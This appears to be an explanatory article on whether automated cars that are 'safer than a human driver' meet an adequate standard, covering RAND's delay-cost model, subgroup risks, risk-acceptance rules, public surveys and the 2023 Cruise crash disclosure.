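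A road regulator could likewise require, for example, that after any single fault a car can still stop from 30 mph within 26 metres on dry asphalt, twice the normal distance. Engineers could test that without estimating how often the fault occurs. The rule would cover broken equipment, but not software that fails to respond to a pedestrian whom every sensor recorded.

Another objection is that aviation moves slowly. SAE International and EUROCAE formed their joint AI committee in 2019, and its first ML standard was still a draft in October 2026. EUROCAE does not expect the committee's work on reinforcement learning until June 2027. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND have argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to deaths that cars merely better than human drivers could prevent. Their argument is stronger for roads, where many people already die, than for airlines,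 where a new system has to improve on a very good safety record.

Cost is a weaker objection for software than for hardware. A company pays for hazard analysis, reviews and testing once per design, however many cars it builds. If that work cost a billion dollars, it would add $250,000 to each car in a fleet of 4,000 but only $1,000 to each car in a fleet of a million. Extra sensors, computers and brake circuits have to be bought for every car.

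## Is "safer than a human driver" a sufficient standard?

The main argument for allowing automated cars as soon as they are safer than human drivers is that more people would be hurt or killed in crashes if we waited. Critics mostly agree that the cars should do less harm than human drivers, but they want further conditions.

### What waiting could cost

The best-known estimate of the deaths that delaying automated cars would cause comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains the model behind it. The user chooses the assumptions, including how much Americans will drive, how quickly they will switch to automated cars, and how safe those cars will be at first and later. The model estimates yearly deaths with and without automated cars under those assumptions, but does not predict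 whether they will come true.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 possible futures that researchers simulated. In one, people can buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures.

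A much simpler calculation shows where the difference comes from:

lives saved in a year = deaths expected without automated cars × automated share of miles × reduction in the death rate

The table assumes 40,000 deaths a year without automated cars and straight-line growth in both their use and their safety. The last two rows use different assumptions from RAND's.

| When the cars go on sale, and how safe they are | Lives saved by 2070 |
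|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| 2040, 90% safer | 430,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer, never improving | 96,000 |
| 2026, 90% safer | 835,000 |

The first two results are about a quarter lower than RAND's, but the ratio between them is almost the same. Very little of the benefit comes from cars only slightly better than people. In the first row, 7% of the lives saved come in the 15 years before the cars reach 90%, and nearly all the rest come from having excellent cars in wide use sooner.

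The result therefore depends on how much the early cars improve and how long the wait is. If the early cars never improved, waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect ones would save more than four times as many lives. If developers could make the cars 90% safer by 2026 using only test fleets, waiting would cause almost no additional deaths.

Kalra acknowledged that public acceptance matters just as much. She told RAND that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and that the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this had no influence on the research.

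### What has happened since 2017

Autonomous vehicles have spread far more slowly than in RAND's early scenario. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo accounts for about one in every 16,500 miles driven in the United States. Regulation is only part of the reason, since no company had a driverless car ready to sell to the public in 2020.

The evidence is mixed on whether cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. *The Enemy of Good* assumes they do. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog post, goes further and describes a technology that improves faster the more risk its developers take. But Waymo's cars already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles, and 82% fewer after 271 million, so most of the improvement over the average driver evidently came before the fleet was large. However,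 Waymo discovered some of its problems with floods and freeway closures only once it had thousands of cars in service.

Waymo's results also make the original choice less relevant to its current service. On surface streets in fair weather, its reduction in injury crashes is well above 10% and not far below RAND's "nearly perfect" 90%. Its record is still too short to judge its effect on deaths, and other American companies have not published enough data to show whether their reductions exceed 10%.

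Because of that lack of data, a regulator could not confirm that a new car met the 10% rule before approving it. Under the method Kalra and Paddock used for their 2016 estimates, detecting a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 50 billion miles of driving, or about 250 years at Waymo's current pace. Kalra conceded in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

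### Safer than which human?

"Human driver" can mean the average driver, a sober and attentive one, or one whose car has modern driver assistance, and these drivers have very different crash rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause 100 deaths over a given distance. Drunk or distracted drivers cause 40 of those deaths in 10% of the miles, and modern driver assistance would prevent a fifth of the deaths that other drivers cause. Automated cars that are 10% safer than the average driver would cause 90 deaths over the same distance. Sober, attentive drivers would cause about 67, or about 53 with driver assistance.

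| Human driver | Deaths over the same distance | The automated car is |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 10% safer |
| Sober and attentive | 67 | 35% more dangerous |
| Sober and attentive, with modern driver assistance | 53 | 69% more dangerous |

The right comparison depends partly on whose driving the car replaces. Even a mediocre automated car could save lives if it takes home people who would otherwise drive drunk. But a car that is safer than the national average could still increase deaths if its first buyers are careful drivers who already own new cars.

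Driver assistance can also hide how dangerous an automated driver is. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). In their example, a fleet has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars only because every vehicle has automatic emergency braking. Turning on the automated driver makes each car more dangerous, but the automatic braking more than offsets the added risk. They cite an analysis of a supervised automation feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

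This does not seem to explain much of Waymo's advantage, which was almost as large when Swiss Re compared its insurance claims with those of newer human-driven cars. A company with a smaller advantage would need to make the same comparison before claiming that its software drives more safely than humans.

### When a better average puts someone else at risk

A fleet can reduce total deaths while killing more people in a particular group. Koopman and Widen quote the example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians never agreed to the exchange and may not benefit from it. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same point about cyclists, and adds that counting only the total assumes saving the most lives is all that matters.

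Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) required automated driving to do less harm than human driving, but it put the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations". It also said that people who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commission did allow developers to program cars to minimise the number of casualties, provided this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who those few will be. A car that is worse at detecting children fails this test, because parents know in advance whose risk has gone up. The commission was discussing how a car should act in an unavoidable crash, but the reasoning also applies to a fleet's overall record.

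One reply is that a strict ban on making any group worse off would be impossible to enforce before a car is deployed. Showing that a car matches the average human death rate takes 275 million miles without a death. For a group that accounts for 1% of road deaths, such as children of a certain age, it would take 27.5 billion miles without a death in that group. A strict rule could therefore keep a car off the road for decades even if it was safer for everyone.

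A more practical rule would require developers to test detection separately for children, wheelchair users, road workers and other vulnerable groups, and to act if crashes start to show a pattern. Waymo's published results show no sign that risk has shifted from occupants to pedestrians, since its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. But that figure combines all pedestrians, so it could hide a problem with a small group.

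A company can also shift harm from future road users to present ones by releasing a car that is more dangerous than a human driver to gain experience that will make later models safer. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial. The objection is weaker against Kalra and Groves's scenario, in which the early cars are already 10% safer than the average driver, but it still has some force because nobody can verify a 10% advantage when the cars are released.

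### No credit for good driving elsewhere

A human driver who ran a red light and killed a pedestrian on a crossing would probably be negligent in law, and a court would not excuse the driver for having driven safely for 40 years. Koopman and Widen argue that the same standard should apply when a computer is driving, with the manufacturer responsible, and that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse causing a death through negligence.

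People who judge safety by the average can accept this without giving up their position. A court can make a manufacturer pay for one death without deciding whether the whole fleet should stay on the road. Hospitals pay for negligent operations and stay open, because closing them would lead to more deaths. Liability also gives the company a reason to fix the fault.

The two positions lead to different conclusions when negligent behaviour is frequent or deliberate. For example, a company might calculate that rolling slowly through stop signs is safe and saves time. Koopman and Widen say that a company that considers a traffic law too strict should obey it while lobbying to change it. They note that Tesla had to recall cars whose software did not stop completely at stop signs.

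Counting only the crashes a car is blamed for can also make it seem safer than it is. In another of their examples, robotaxis brake so unexpectedly that other drivers hit them from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The police always blame the driver behind, but people still get hurt. Koopman and Widen would therefore require an automated fleet both to be in fewer crashes than human drivers and to cause fewer.

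Known defects raise a similar problem. In a talk, Koopman (2024) pointed out that regulators order recalls over patterns of loss, and proposed defining risk to include them. The German commission said manufacturers must keep monitoring the systems they have delivered and improve them where technically possible and reasonable. On this view, a car that repeatedly enters closed lanes has a fault its maker must correct, however well it drives elsewhere.

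Taking a fleet off the road to fix a defect can do more harm than the defect. Based on Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 50 fewer injury crashes a month than human drivers would have over the same distance. If Waymo withdrew every car for a month to fix a fault that injured one person, and people drove those miles instead, far more people would get hurt. This is a good argument against withdrawing the whole fleet, but it does little to justify leaving the fault unfixed. California addressed the problem with closed lanes by barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, while letting them keep operating on surface streets.

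### Four rules for accepting a risk

Engineers and regulators use several rules to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the same car can pass one and fail another. For example, an imaginary robotaxi fleet might injure 60 people over a distance in which average drivers would injure 100 and the city's existing taxis would injure 50. Adding a $200 sensor to each car would prevent five of the 60 injuries. Another four happen because the cars sometimes fail to stop for school buses, which the company could fix with a software update.

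| Rule | What it requires | Verdict on the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human driving | Acceptable: 60 is less than 100 |
| At least as good as the existing system | No more harm than the service it replaces | Not acceptable: the taxis injure only 50 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Every safety measure whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit | Not acceptable until the company fits the sensor |
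| No unreasonable risk | No risk that society would consider unreasonable in the circumstances | Probably not acceptable until the company fixes the school-bus fault |

*Positive risk balance* is the easiest to explain, but it gives a company no reason to improve once its cars are safer than human drivers. The "existing system" rule, which comes from French railway engineering, protects passengers from a worse service, but it could also block a robotaxi that would mostly replace private cars rather than taxis.

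Koopman and Widen identify "as low as reasonably practicable" as the main British criterion. It maintains pressure to improve, but someone has to decide how much money is worth spending to prevent an injury. They identify "no unreasonable risk" as the prevailing rule in the United States and the European Union. It can account for children, negligence and known defects, but it is so vague that a company and a regulator may interpret it very differently.

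The rules can be combined, and the German commission in effect did so. It made a positive risk balance a condition of licensing and also said that the technology should prevent accidents "wherever this is practically possible". Koopman goes further, saying in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International that companies should make their cars acceptable on every count before trying to optimise safety or profit.

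No calculation can settle which rule is right. Bloomfield and Rushby say that whether a risk is tolerable is a social and political question, and that the answer depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They note that societies tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains.

### How safe do people want the cars to be?

Most people say they want much more than a 10% improvement. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,745 Americans. They asked 873 of them how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the rest the same about a human driver. Only 11% of the first group would accept a self-driving taxi that was 10% safer than the average driver.

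People overrate their own driving, which is one reason a car that is merely "safer than a human driver" may not satisfy them. In one survey, the median respondent thought accidents would fall by 66% if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. To someone who believes this, a car slightly safer than the average driver would seem less safe than driving themselves.

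Overconfidence in their own driving does not fully explain why people want self-driving cars to be safer than most human drivers. In an online experiment with 1,925 people, respondents wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than about 68% of drivers, but a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79%. When the researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, that half rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but did not significantly lower their demands on self-driving cars.

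In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent used a less direct method with 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China. Each person saw a series of injury and death rates, for either human-driven or self-driving cars, and said which were acceptable. The researchers compared the rates that the same share of respondents accepted for each type of car. For deaths, respondents implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. For injuries, the figures were 4.0 and 2.4.

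These answers are a poor guide to what people will do. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept human-driven cars only if the death rate were no more than about an eighth of the country's real rate, yet South Koreans still drive. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in their first survey misunderstood the percentage scale. Most respondents in these studies had also never had the chance to ride in a driverless car.

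Attitudes can also change quickly. American Automobile Association polls found that the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. By early 2025, the association found that about six in ten drivers were afraid.

Promises of safety may worsen the reaction to a crash. Shariff and colleagues describe earlier research in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a faulty smoke alarm than for one caused by a faulty refrigerator. People feel betrayed when something that is supposed to protect them hurts them. A company that advertises its cars as safer than human drivers risks the same reaction.

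### What Cruise did after the crash

How companies behave after a crash also affects trust. In slides for another talk, Koopman (2024) lists withholding information among the actions that damage trust in the industry. To build trust, he recommends that companies be more open about incidents, accept their share of responsibility, and publish their release criteria in advance.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

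Cruise staff met officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The California DMV later said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video. The firm found no proof that staff had meant to deceive anyone, but staff had not told the officials about the dragging.

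The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

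Poor disclosure was one of several causes. General Motors blamed the cost of expanding the service and growing competition, and the limited data available suggest that Cruise's cars crashed more often than Waymo's. The crash also exposed a fault in how the car responded to a collision. But a human driver had started the sequence of events, and Cruise might have kept more of the regulators' confidence if it had described the dragging at the first meeting. Regulators rely on companies to report their own crashes, so a company that leaves out the worst part of one crash casts doubt on its statistics for the others.
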